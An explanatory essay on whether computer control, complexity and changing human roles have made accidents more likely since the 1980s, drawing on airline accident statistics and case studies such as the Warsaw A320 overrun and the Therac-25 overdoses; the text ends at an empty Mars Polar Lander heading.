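# How computer control, complexity, new technology and changing human roles have affected accident risk since the 1980s

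## What changed in safety-critical engineering after 1980?

Safety engineering aims to prevent accidents in aircraft, reactors, chemical plants, medical machines and other equipment that can kill people or do serious damage. Engineers devised many of its standard methods between the late 1940s and the late 1960s, when people or mechanical devices usually controlled the equipment directly. Since about 1980, computers have taken over much of that work. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has long argued that computer control and three related changes brought kinds of accident that the older methods do not catch. Yet airline accident rates fell steeply over the same decades. It is therefore not obvious whether the changes made accidents more likely, and answering that question first requires some definitions.

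### Accident, hazard, safety and reliability

An accident is an unplanned event that causes a loss. In the lecture slides *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, Leveson counts death, injury, property damage, pollution, a failed mission and even a late product launch as losses. By this definition, a space probe crash is an accident even if nobody is nearby.

A hazard is a system state that can lead to an accident under some conditions. Leveson, in *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*, gives the example of a car whose steering moves without a command. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on the circumstances and the driver's skill, which the designer does not control. But the designer can keep the car out of that state, so safety engineers spend most of their effort on hazards.

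A system is safety-critical, as the term is used here, if its misbehaviour can kill, injure or do serious damage, whether or not anything has broken. Flight controls, ventilators, train brakes and reactor shutdown systems all qualify. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines such systems as those in which failures or malfunctions can harm users, the public or the environment. That is slightly too narrow here, because a machine can also hurt someone while working exactly as its designers intended. The same report describes a separate standard, ISO 21448, for such cases in autonomous systems.

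Safety has two common definitions. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) defines it as the absence of accidents. The National Academies committee treats it as a matter of degree and considers a system safe when its risk, which combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, is below the level society tolerates. Leveson's definition is a good goal for designers, but the committee's is more useful for comparing decades because no industry has had zero accidents for long.

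Reliability, by contrast, is the probability that a part or system meets its specification for a given time under given conditions. Leveson gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because they were not designed to stop a car in so short a distance.

Reliability and safety are different properties. A chemical plant that meets its production schedule every day while leaking toxic material into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Traditional Hazard Analysis* gives the example of an aircraft engine that will not start on the ground, which is unreliable but safe because it delays the passengers without hurting them. Improving one property can sometimes worsen the other. If a designer makes a pressure tank stronger, it will burst less often, but it will burst at a higher pressure and may do more damage.

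The distinction between safety and reliability matters because engineers have often treated them as the same property. Someone who equates them will try to prevent accidents with better parts and more spares, which works well as long as broken parts cause the accidents.

### Four old methods and four changes

Leveson has for years shown her audiences a slide, with a copyright date of June 2011, that puts the problem on a timeline running from 1940 to 2020. In the early part of the timeline stand four methods of hazard analysis, which is a systematic search for the ways a system could reach a hazard. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes give their origins:

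- Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA): 1949, in a US military document, MIL-P-1629.
- Fault tree analysis: 1961, at Bell Laboratories, for the Minuteman nuclear missile.
- Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP): the early 1960s, at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries.
- Event tree analysis: 1967, for nuclear power stations.

Other sources give dates that differ by a few years, which matters little. Boeing, which applied fault trees to the Minuteman, dates them to 1962, and the University of Nottingham's *current challenges and future solutions for system safety analysis* puts event trees as late as 1974.

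Leveson's slide lists what came after these methods: the introduction of computer control, exponential increases in complexity, new technology, and changes in human roles. She notes that the methods assume component failures cause accidents. The argument depends on that assumption, because a method's age doesn't make it wrong (engineers still use Newton's mechanics) and the slide contains no accident figures. If the assumption is no longer true, engineers have a problem regardless of how old their methods are.

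Computer control means that software, rather than a person or mechanical device, determines or carries out the commands that govern a physical process. In an older airliner, cables ran from the pilot's control column towards the tail, and pulling the column moved the surfaces that pitch the nose up. In a "fly-by-wire" airliner such as the Airbus A320, the pilot's stick sends an electrical signal to computers, which calculate how far the surfaces should move. Leveson points out in her paper on cars that mechanical linkages kept designs fairly simple because engineers can physically connect only so many rods and cables, but software has no such limit.

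In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson defines complexity as "intellectual unmanageability", the point at which designers can no longer think through everything a system might do. On her slide she describes its growth as "exponential" but gives no rate or unit, so the word is better read as a description of how a system's possible states multiply than as a measured trend. Each on-off element a designer adds doubles the number of states. A cockpit panel with ten independent warning lights has 1,024 possible combinations, and a technician could test them all. TCAS II, a computer system that warns crews of an impending collision, is compulsory on nearly all US commercial aircraft. Leveson's model of its logic has about 10^40 states, as many as 133 on-off switches would have, which is far too many to test.

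New technology, as a separate factor, means machines and materials with which engineers have little operating experience. In open surgery, a surgeon can feel the tissue by hand, but a surgeon using a robot sits at a console, watches a camera image and steers instruments on mechanical arms. The hospital may have a century of experience with what goes wrong in open surgery, but much of it will not help staff predict what goes wrong with the arms.

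The change in human roles is clear in chemical plants. Operators once controlled the process directly, opening and closing valves by following a written procedure. Today a control system moves the valves while the operator watches on a screen and steps in if something looks wrong. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, considers this job harder because it requires problem-solving that is difficult to write down in advance as a procedure. Operators once made errors that looked more like random slips, but now they make errors because they are confused about the state of the plant.

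These four changes are connected. Computer control is the most important of the new technologies, as Leveson says in the same paper. It also made much of the complexity possible, and it is why the plant operator has become a supervisor. It would therefore be very hard to work out what share of a set of accidents each change had caused.

### The longer list of 2004, and when the changes began

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, published seven years before the slide's copyright date, has a longer list, with seven changes since the Second World War. It includes digital technology, complexity and the relationship between people and automation, along with several changes that the slide omits or groups under "new technology".

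One change is that engineers have less time to learn from each design. Leveson writes that early in the twentieth century it took 30 years on average to turn a basic technical discovery into a commercial product, and that it now takes two or three, with the product perhaps obsolete in five. She cites no study for these numbers, and they surely vary a great deal between a phone and a reactor. Her argument is still plausible. Engineers have traditionally improved safety by operating a design, investigating its accidents and correcting the next version, an approach called "fly-fix-fly". This stops working if the design is obsolete before they have learned from its accidents.

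She also lists new hazards. Older accident models treat an accident as energy that escapes control, such as an explosion or a fall, but lost or wrong information can now also cause physical, scientific or financial losses. In the 2011 book, where the list grows to nine entries, she adds hazards that mostly have little to do with computers: man-made chemicals in food, the unknown side effects of drugs, and antibiotic-resistant microbes.

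The two remaining additions concern society more than machines. Leveson argues that people have become less tolerant of single accidents because the losses can be so large. A spacecraft, for example, may take ten years and up to a billion dollars to build, so learning from the first loss is not enough. She also argues that responsibility for safety has been moving from individuals to governments, as people can no longer control the risks around them and demand regulation. Both points may well be right, but neither implies that accidents have become more likely. A public used to safe flying could demand more of regulators after each crash even as crashes become rarer.

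The starting date given for these changes has varied. In 2004 it was the Second World War. Leveson's 2016 talk, *My 36 Years in System Safety*, listed much the same changes as those of the past 36 years, which dates them from 1980, and the 2026 paper dates them from the 1970s. But by Leveson's own account in the paper on cars, system safety engineering arose in the 1950s because the first intercontinental missiles combined unprecedented complexity with advanced new technology. Fault tree analysis, one of the methods that the four changes are supposed to have made inadequate, also came out of missile engineering, so complexity and new technology were already growing when engineers devised it. The other two changes, computers in direct control of everyday machinery and people reduced to supervising them, are much more plausibly new since about 1980.

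### Three claims about risk

In April 2012, an MIT News article on Leveson's work said that growing complexity makes systems more vulnerable to accidents and that traditional safety engineering is not very effective in keeping new systems safe. In the 2026 paper, Leveson writes in consecutive sentences that the old approaches are becoming less effective and that new causes of losses are appearing. Such passages contain up to three claims that are easy to mistake for one: that accidents became more frequent, that new kinds of accident appeared, and that the old methods miss the new kinds. Any one of these could be true while another is false, and the evidence for each is different.

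Comparing accident frequency over time requires a rate, such as accidents per flight, per mile or per treatment, with the same definition of an accident throughout. Counts alone are not enough because the number of flights, cars and patients has also changed. If an airline industry doubles its flights and has 50% more accidents, each flight is 25% less likely to end in one. The National Academies committee cites a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets in 2022.

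Even a good series of accident rates doesn't show what caused a change. The rate could fall even if computers caused some accidents, because better engines, training and weather forecasts might have prevented many more. Isolating the effect of computer control would require comparing similar machines with and without it, in the same years and in similar use.

Leveson sometimes makes claims about how often accidents happen. In her 2011 book, she writes that whenever inventions outran engineering knowledge in the past, risk and accidents rose and stayed high until the knowledge caught up. More often she makes a weaker claim, such as the one in the paper on cars that accidents from hardware failure are being reduced while another type is "increasing in importance".

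Leveson distinguishes component-failure accidents, which begin when one or more parts break or stop working as specified, from component-interaction accidents, in which every part works as specified but their combined behaviour is unsafe. One well-investigated case is enough to show that component-interaction accidents exist. Showing that they have become common takes far more evidence, because somebody has to classify a whole population of accidents by the same rules. A growing share can also mislead, because it can rise while both kinds of accident become rarer. If an industry goes from 100 accidents a year, ten of them component-interaction accidents, to 20 a year, eight of them component-interaction accidents, the share rises from 10% to 40%.

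How accidents are classified is also open to dispute. In the 2004 paper, Leveson complains that most of the reports she had examined on recent aerospace accidents involving software went no further than assigning blame, usually to the operators. If she is right, a database built on such reports will attribute many accidents to "pilot error" that a different investigator would have attributed to the design of the automation, and so will understate the new kinds of accident. The opposite bias is also possible, because once engineers have a name for component-interaction accidents, they will start to find them where earlier investigators did not look.

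Testing the claim about the old methods would require two competent teams to analyse the same system, one with an old method and one with a newer one, without knowing which flaws had later caused trouble. An accident at a plant that had passed a HAZOP study would not prove the claim, since the team may have done the study badly or the managers may have ignored the result. Leveson concedes in the 2026 paper that very few scientific comparisons exist between HAZOP and her own method. The claim also does not depend on the accidents being new. A search that looks only for broken parts would have missed a bad design in 1950 as well, and Leveson partly admits this in the 2011 book when she says that the old assumptions no longer fit today's systems, "if they ever did".

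## Did accidents become more frequent as computers took control?

Airliners offer the best test of whether accidents became more frequent, because computers took over their controls early and manufacturers have counted both crashes and flights since the late 1950s. The number of crashes per flight has fallen steeply. The February 2026 edition of Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* sorts Western-built jets into four generations by technology. It gives each generation's fatal accident rate as a ten-year average, because a single year has too few accidents for a reliable rate.

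| Generation | In service from | Examples | What was new | Ten-year average ends | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Comet, Boeing 707 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | about 1981 | 2.45 |
| Second | 1964 | Boeing 727, DC-9 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | about 2008 | 1.11 |
| Third | 1980 | Boeing 757, Airbus A310 | Glass cockpit, flight management system | 2025 | 0.14 |
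| Fourth | 1988 | Airbus A320, Boeing 777 | Fly-by-wire | 2025 | 0.04 |

The rate of fatal accidents in which a crew flies a sound aircraft into the ground, known as controlled flight into terrain, is 87% lower for third-generation jets than for second-generation jets. Crews of earlier jets had to work out their position from separate instruments. Third-generation jets have glass cockpits, in which screens replace most of the dials. One screen shows the aircraft on a map, and a computer called the flight management system stores the route and can direct the autopilot to follow it. These jets also have a terrain warning system, which compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of the ground and gives a spoken warning to pull up if the aircraft is about to hit it.

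Fly-by-wire made flight envelope protection possible. Because the pilot's commands pass through a computer, the computer can block any that would take the aircraft outside its flight envelope, the range of speeds and angles within which it can fly safely. If an A320 pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the computers normally keep the nose from rising so far that the wings can no longer hold the aircraft up. Fatal losses of control in flight are 91% less frequent per flight in fourth-generation aircraft than in third-generation aircraft. Runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of the runway, are 60% less frequent. Airbus attributes part of the reduction in excursions to systems that calculate during a landing whether the aircraft can stop on the remaining runway.

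Airlines flew about 35.2 million jet flights in 2025, and Airbus counted three fatal accidents. At the second generation's rate, airlines would have had about 39, or one every nine days. At the fourth generation's rate, they would have had 1.4.

The decline has continued since fly-by-wire arrived. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the fatal accident rate was 60% lower in 2016–2025 than in the previous ten years, and the rate of all accidents was 35% lower. The number of fatal accidents fell less than the rate, by about half, because departures rose by 22% over the same period. The airlines' trade association, IATA, reports one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

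### Three, eight or twelve fatal accidents

These publications give different numbers of fatal accidents for 2025. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) has the highest number, four times that of the two manufacturers.

| Source | Aircraft covered | Air India crash | Fatal accidents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Western-built jets for over 40 passengers | left out | 3 |
| Boeing | Jets over 27 tonnes, except Soviet, Russian and Chinese ones | left out | 3 |
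| IATA | Jets and turboprops of at least 5.7 tonnes | included | 8 |
| Flight Safety Foundation | All types certified for more than 14 passengers | included | 12 |

Most of the gap exists because the sources cover different aircraft. Half of IATA's eight accidents involved turboprops (propeller aircraft with turbine engines), and the Foundation's database includes the DC-3, a design from the 1930s.

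The two best-known tables omit the worst crash of 2025, in which an Air India Boeing 787 lost thrust just after take-off from Ahmedabad in June and 260 people died, 19 of them on the ground. The manufacturers that publish the tables leave out accidents of unknown cause until an official investigation classifies them, and investigators had not established the cause of this one by the time of publication. The omission is odd, especially as the 787 is a fly-by-wire jet, but including the crash would raise the fourth generation's average by no more than about 0.01, since that generation made some 21 million flights in 2025 alone.

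None of this affects the trend much, because each organisation applies one set of rules to all its years. Where the effect of those rules has changed over time, the figures understate the improvement. IATA counts an accident if the damage exceeds $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. It has not adjusted the dollar figure for inflation since 2005, so it now counts milder accidents than it did then.

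Airliner crashes have become rarer and, so far, no deadlier. Boeing's totals work out to 48 deaths on board per fatal accident up to 2015 and 36 since then, or 42 if the Air India crash is included. In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), the US National Research Council had warned that bigger airliners and greater automation could make crashes rarer but worse.

### How much of the credit belongs to computers?

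The first generation's 2.45 dates from the 1970s and the fourth's 0.04 from the last ten years, and much besides the computers changed in between. In the 1980s, airlines adopted crew resource management, training that teaches co-pilots to challenge a captain's mistakes and captains to listen. Later they set up safety management systems to collect reports of hazards and near misses and act on them before anyone is hurt. Airbus itself attributes a notable part of the improvement to regulation, training and safety culture. Boeing's figures also count against crediting computers alone, because fatal accident rates fell sharply in the first decade of jet travel, well before computers flew the aircraft.

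Some safety computers advise people without taking control. When a terrain warning system sounds, the pilot still has to pull up. The 87% fall is good evidence that computers can prevent accidents, but much weaker evidence about what happens when they take over the controls.

The third and fourth generations are easier to compare because their averages cover the same ten years, but the aircraft differ in age and in who flies them. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved third-generation jets. A regional jet collided with an army helicopter near Washington, and a 32-year-old cargo 747 veered off a runway in Hong Kong. The third aircraft, a 34-year-old cargo MD-11, lost an engine from its wing during takeoff, a failure that fly-by-wire would not have prevented.

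Differences between airlines are at least as large as the difference between these two generations. In 2025, IATA's members had 0.72 accidents of all kinds per million flights, compared with 3.09 for other airlines. According to Boeing, airlines based in western and central Africa lost about 60 times as many jets per departure from 2016 to 2025 as those in North America, although the African figure is based on only six aircraft. Richer and better-run airlines generally buy newer jets, so those jets would look safer even if their technology did not reduce accidents.

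Boeing's figures for individual aircraft types allow a closer comparison. The older versions of the A320 family and the Boeing 737 "Next Generation", which arrived about ten years later, are similar in size and compete for the same routes. Both have glass cockpits, but only the A320 has fly-by-wire and envelope protection. Over their whole service lives, airlines have lost 0.17 A320s per million departures, including 0.07 per million in accidents that killed people on board or outside. The 737's rates are practically the same, at 0.16 and 0.08. The A320's record goes back to the late 1980s, when flying was more dangerous, so it might have lower rates than the 737 if both were compared over the same years. Still, if fly-by-wire alone had cut fatal accidents by two-thirds, some of that reduction should be visible in these figures.

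Envelope protection does seem to reduce loss of control, the type of accident it is meant to prevent. The 91% figure overstates the benefit, because Airbus calculates it over each generation's whole life, which for the third generation includes the 1980s. But in the last ten years, fourth-generation jets had no fatal loss-of-control accidents in what must have been well over 100 million flights. At the third generation's recent rate of 0.06 per million, at least six would have been expected. Part of that rate reflects a software problem, though, because Airbus counts the Boeing 737 MAX as third-generation, and two of them crashed after their software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

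Airbus also has an interest in the result. It introduced the first fourth-generation jet and built the aircraft that made 79% of that generation's flights in 2025, while every version of its main rival, the Boeing 737, is classed in an earlier generation. This is a reason to be careful with the categories and explanations, but not to doubt the fall itself, since Boeing reports one just as steep and would gain nothing from a table that favours Airbus.

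### Deaths that involve computers

Outside the airlines, few people have tried to count computer-related accidents. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie counted accidental deaths related to computers in a 1994 study, reprinted in his book *Knowing Machines* (1996). He read every issue of *Software Engineering Notes*, a newsletter in which the computer scientist Peter Neumann had long collected reports of computer failures, and looked for an official inquiry or independent investigation into each death he found. Because the newsletter relied mostly on the English-language press, which seldom covers a single death in a factory, he also asked robot makers and Britain's workplace safety regulator about such deaths.

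MacKenzie counted a death if a computer was causally important to the accident, even when the computer had worked and people had misunderstood it. He left out weapons that killed as intended, and civilian bystanders in wars. By the end of 1992, he had found about 1,100 deaths worldwide:

- Physical causes, nearly all of them radio or other electromagnetic interference: 48.
- Software errors: 30.
- Problems in the interaction between people and computers: 988, plus "tens" of cancer patients who received too little radiation at an English hospital.
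- Cases with too little information to classify: about nine.

He gave the total as 1,100 ± 1,000. Stricter definitions could bring it down to about 100, and a correction for missing reports could roughly double it.

Software errors account for under 3% of the deaths, while well over 90% involve problems in the interaction between people and machines. Three events make up three-quarters of the count: the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by a US warship, the shooting down of a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, and the crash of a sightseeing flight in Antarctica. Someone could reasonably object to including any of them, but even without all three, interaction problems account for more than twice as many deaths as physical causes and software errors combined.

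MacKenzie's total can't show whether computers made accidents more frequent. He had no figures for how many computers were in use or for how long, and no way to count the people who would have died without computers. He did conclude that computer-related accidents had not so far been a major cause of death. Eric Laithwaite, an engineer who reviewed the book in *Hi-tech, low tech, best tech*, thought this too obvious to state, since more than 4,000 people had died on British roads in 1992.

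Updating the count would be hard, as two later crashes on a list by the trade publication eWeek show. In 1995, an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. A jury held the maker of its flight management system 17% responsible, so a researcher could add 159 deaths, 27, or none. Two years later, a Korean airliner crashed on Guam, killing more than 200 people, after a software problem had impaired a radar system that could have warned of the danger. The aircraft would also have crashed if nobody had ever built the warning system. If a count includes such deaths, it can rise as people install more safety computers, even if those computers only ever save lives.

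### Recalls of medical devices and cars

People also often cite recall figures. According to the National Research Council, the US Food and Drug Administration attributed 242 of the 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998, or 7.7%, to faulty software. In almost 80% of those 242, the manufacturer had introduced the defect while changing software already in use. From 1990 to 2000, software problems led to the recall of over 200,000 pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, 41% of all those recalled. These figures are decades old, and many more devices contain software today.

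A rise in recalls does not necessarily mean that accidents have become more frequent. A recall is a decision to correct or withdraw a product, sometimes before anyone has been hurt, and it may cover a dozen machines or a million. Recalls can increase because products have become more dangerous, because more of them contain software, or because regulators and manufacturers have become more careful. Underreporting makes it even harder to tell whether accidents have increased. In a 1986 study of more than 1,000 medical device failures, US government auditors found that only 1% had been reported to the Food and Drug Administration.

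Nothing suggests that software's share of deaths from device failures equals its 7.7% share of recalls. It could be far lower if most software recalls fix minor faults, or far higher if the faults are concentrated in pacemakers and radiation machines. The agency's database records almost 30,000 deaths from device failures between 1985 and 2005, but 7.7% of that, about 2,300, is not a reliable estimate of deaths from software.

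Car recalls are no better as a measure. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen the driver-attention checks in Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, but it did so through a software update that owners might not have noticed. Schneier on Security's *On Robots Killing People* (2023) gives a more direct measure of harm, citing official estimates that Autopilot had been implicated in more than 40 deaths since 2016. That figure is not adjusted for miles driven with Autopilot on. Operators of driverless taxis do publish miles as well as crashes.

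### The three claims against the record

The figures show that airline accidents did not become more frequent as computers took control. Computers may still have caused some accidents while other improvements prevented more, but the figures cannot rule this out because no airline flies modern jets without computers for comparison. For medical devices, factories and ordinary cars, the counts and recalls do not establish whether accidents became more frequent.

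Testing the claim that new kinds of accident appeared requires different data. Published accident categories are not enough, because categories such as "loss of control" describe how a flight ended, and a flight can end that way because of ice, a confused crew or a badly specified computer. Airbus attributes only 5% of the fatal accidents since 2005 to the failure of a system or component, but the other 95% cannot be assumed to be what Leveson calls component-interaction accidents. Boeing's tables even list the two 737 MAX crashes, which involved the same flaw, separately, one under loss of control and the other under component failure. To count accidents of the new kind, someone would have to reread the investigation reports, and many are not available. The Flight Safety Foundation found final reports for only about 41% of the fatal airline accidents of 2020–2024.

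Accident rates are also no test of the claim that older methods of hazard analysis miss the new kinds of accident. A low rate might mean that engineers found the hazards through analysis before the aircraft flew, or that they missed them but airlines and regulators learned from the first crash quickly enough to prevent a second.

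## How can software cause an accident when nothing has failed?

Individual cases show how software causes accidents in a way that accident rates cannot. In the clearest cases, the sensors, computers and engines all work as their designers specified, and the aircraft still runs off the end of the runway. The differences between software and the mechanical parts it replaced help explain how this happens.

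Software does not wear out. A brake pad gets thinner with use, but a program's instructions are the same after ten years as on the first day. Leveson calls software "pure design" in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*. The computer that runs a program can break, but an error in the program has been there since someone wrote the code.

Software also repeats an error whenever the same conditions return, so carrying a spare, the usual protection against broken parts, works less well against software errors. If each of two pumps has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking during a flight, and they break independently, both will break on only one flight in a million. Two computers running the same program do not make errors independently. Prokop (2024), in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, points out that a single software error would normally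 affect all of a spacecraft's computers at once. This happened in 1996, when both guidance computers on the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down because of the same unexpected value.

Software also lacks the physical limits that kept mechanical linkages simple. A programmer can make a command depend on four conditions in a single line of code, but each condition has to be right in every situation the machine will encounter, and checking that takes much more work than adding the condition.

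### Coding errors and requirements errors

A program has a coding error if it does not do what its specification says. A requirements error is a mistake or gap in the specification itself, so software can meet the specification and still be dangerous.

Suppose a boiler's specification requires the computer to open a relief valve when the pressure exceeds 10 bar. If the programmer types 100 instead of 10, a test at 11 bar will reveal the coding error. But suppose the specification doesn't cover what the computer should do if the pressure sensor comes loose and reads zero. If that happens, the computer will keep the valve shut while the pressure rises, even though the program passes every test that engineers write from the specification.

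Programmers never remove all coding errors. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* (2024) cites an estimate that even a very good development process leaves one defect in every 10,000 lines of code. At that rate, the roughly 500,000 lines of flight software on a major NASA mission in the early 2000s would contain about 50 defects. Most would never matter. Leveson and Turner (1993) write in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that most computer-related accidents have involved requirements errors, such as a situation that the specification left out, rather than coding errors, but they give no count to support this.

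### The control loop

Leveson explains such accidents with a control loop. A controller, which can be a person or a computer, sends commands to the process it controls. Sensors send back feedback, which the controller uses to update its process model, or estimate of the process's current state. The controller bases its next command on this model.

A thermostat is a simple controller. The room is the process it controls, "heating on" is a command, and the temperature reading is the feedback. If someone puts the thermostat next to an open window in winter, its process model will be of a cold room, and it will keep the heating on while the rest of the room becomes stifling. The thermostat, sensor and heater all work correctly, so replacing them would not help.

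Leveson argues that accidents involving software or human controllers often happen because the controller's model of the process does not match the actual process. This mismatch can occur even when no part is broken, because a sensor may accurately measure something that usually, but not always, indicates what the controller needs to know.

### Warsaw and Moscow

Airliners slow down after landing partly with thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Reverse thrust in the air could be disastrous, so the A320's software blocks the reversers until the aircraft has landed. Its designers chose weight on the wheels as the sign of landing.

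On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Its crew had added speed because they expected wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. The right main wheels touched the runway about nine seconds before the left ones. The software required weight on both sides before it would allow reverse thrust, so until the left wheels touched down, its process model was "in the air". The pilots, whose process model was "on the ground", commanded reverse thrust, but the software blocked it.

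Wheel speed could have released the spoilers, wing panels that help press the aircraft onto its wheels. But the tyres were hydroplaning, skimming over the water instead of gripping the runway and turning. The aircraft used about 750 metres of runway in those nine seconds, then ran off the end and into an embankment. Two people died.

Leveson presents this as an accident in which the software followed an inadequate design. That is fair but incomplete, because the Polish investigators blamed the crew's decisions first and treated the design features that limited braking as a contributing factor. The software did not create the emergency on its own, since the aircraft had landed too fast, too far along the runway and with a tailwind. If the reversers had opened at once, the aircraft might have stopped in time or at least hit the embankment more slowly.

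In December 2012, a Tupolev Tu-204 of the Russian airline Red Wings landed in Moscow with eight crew members on board. The touchdown was soft, at only 1.12 times normal gravity. In the crosswind, this was not enough to activate the switches that detect weight on the wheels, so the reversers stayed shut, as at Warsaw.

This time the pilots' response made the situation worse. They assumed that the reversers were opening as usual and, because the runway was short, called for high engine power to stop sooner. More power increases braking when the reversers are open, but they were shut, so the engines pushed the Tupolev forwards. It accelerated and eventually hit a highway embankment, and five of the eight crew members died.

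In the Moscow accident, the software and the pilots were both working from a wrong process model. The software treated the aircraft as still in the air, and the pilots believed the reversers were opening. The automation also blocked the command to open the reversers but carried out the command to increase engine power, which made sense only if the reversers were open. Testing the reverser logic and the engine controls separately would not reveal this flaw, since each did what it was meant to do.

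Making the condition for "landed" easier to meet would have helped on both runways, but it would also have made it easier for the reversers to open in flight. A designer has to weigh one danger against the other, however reliable the switches are.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so the best account is the one she and Clark Turner pieced together from lawsuits and regulators' files.

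The machine treated tumours near the surface with a beam of electrons, which magnets spread over a safe area. For deeper tumours, it fired the beam at a target that converted it into X-rays, and a metal cone called a flattener evened them out. The flattener absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times stronger than electron treatment did. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing would weaken it before it reached the patient.

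Makers of such machines traditionally prevented this with hardware interlocks, devices that physically stop the beam if the equipment is in the wrong place. AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. One person wrote the software over several years, starting from code for an older machine.

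AECL carried out a safety analysis in 1983 using a fault tree, but excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. The company also noted, correctly, that software does not wear out. The analysts put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, but did not justify the number.

The first patient was a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, who told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. AECL gave several hospitals much the same answer.

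| Date | Place | Estimated overdose, rads | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Blamed a switch, though it could not reproduce the fault |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Wrote that the machine could not have caused the injury |
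| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Suggested that the patient had received an electric shock |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 in later tests | Reproduced the fault after the hospital's physicist explained how |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Found a second software error |

AECL's replies delayed an investigation and gave hospitals reasons to trust the machine. After the Hamilton accident, AECL modified the switches and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. The physicist at Yakima later wrote that this claim was why the staff there had not believed the machine could be at fault. AECL also told Yakima and Tyler that it knew of no similar accidents, although it had sent an engineer to investigate the Hamilton accident.

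### Eight seconds at the keyboard

Leveson and Turner could trace the Tyler accidents in detail because the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked out how to reproduce them. In both cases the operator had typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, a common slip because most patients received X-rays. The overdose then followed from a timing error:

1. The operator filled in the remaining fields and reached the bottom of the screen. The software treated data entry as complete and began to set the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
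2. She noticed the slip, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were over.
3. The part of the program that set the magnets checked for changes only while it set the first magnet. It missed her correction and left the beam on its X-ray settings.
4. Another part of the program did read the correction, and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
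5. No check compared the beam with the turntable. The screen showed "beam ready", and she turned the beam on.

Programmers call this a race condition, an error in which the result depends on which of several activities finishes first. This is also why AECL's engineers found nothing wrong when they spent a day testing the machine after the March accident. The error was repeatable, but only at an experienced operator's typing speed. Even after Hager told them about the fault, they could not reproduce it until he explained that they had to type faster.

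At the first Tyler accident, the screen displayed "Malfunction 54" and showed a dose of 6 units of radiation instead of 202. The detectors could not measure such a strong beam and gave a low reading. The manual did not explain the code. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose had been either too high or too low.

The machine had only paused, so the operator pressed the "P" key to continue. Operators were used to such pauses. A therapist at another clinic reported that the machine stopped about 40 times on some days because of its dose rate, and the Tyler operator's instructors had told her that there were "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken, so she could not see or hear the patient, who was already getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. He died five months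 later. The patient in the April accident died after three weeks.

In control-loop terms, the operator acted sensibly on a false process model. The screen incorrectly showed that the patient had received too little radiation, so she gave more.

AECL's first remedy was a letter asking hospitals to remove the cap of the "up" key and tape over its contacts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. In January 1987, the Yakima machine overdosed another patient because of a different error. The program stored a number in a single byte, which can hold values from 0 to 255, and added one to it on each pass through a setup routine. The program checked the turntable only if the number was not zero, so it skipped the check on every 256th pass, when the number rolled over to zero. An operator happened to press the "set" button at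 that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in a position meant only for a light.

The Therac-20 contained the same programming error that killed people at Tyler, but its protective circuits made the error only a nuisance. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that the machine blew fuses whenever a new class arrived. He found that the students' unusual ways of editing the screen were triggering the error and that the protective circuits were shutting the machine down.

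Saying that a bug caused the accidents is therefore misleading. In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to check the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November. AECL installed none before the next four overdoses. Such a device would probably have prevented the last overdose, but perhaps not those at Tyler, where the turntable was in the right position for the corrected prescription but the beam was wrong. The final repairs in 1987 included a hardware circuit that stopped the beam after a single excessive pulse, regardless of what the software was doing.

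Leveson and Turner consider the Therac-25 unusual because its accidents involved coding errors. But an FDA reviewer complained in 1986 that the software seemed to have almost no written specification, so for much of the program there was little to check the code against.

### The Mars Polar Lander

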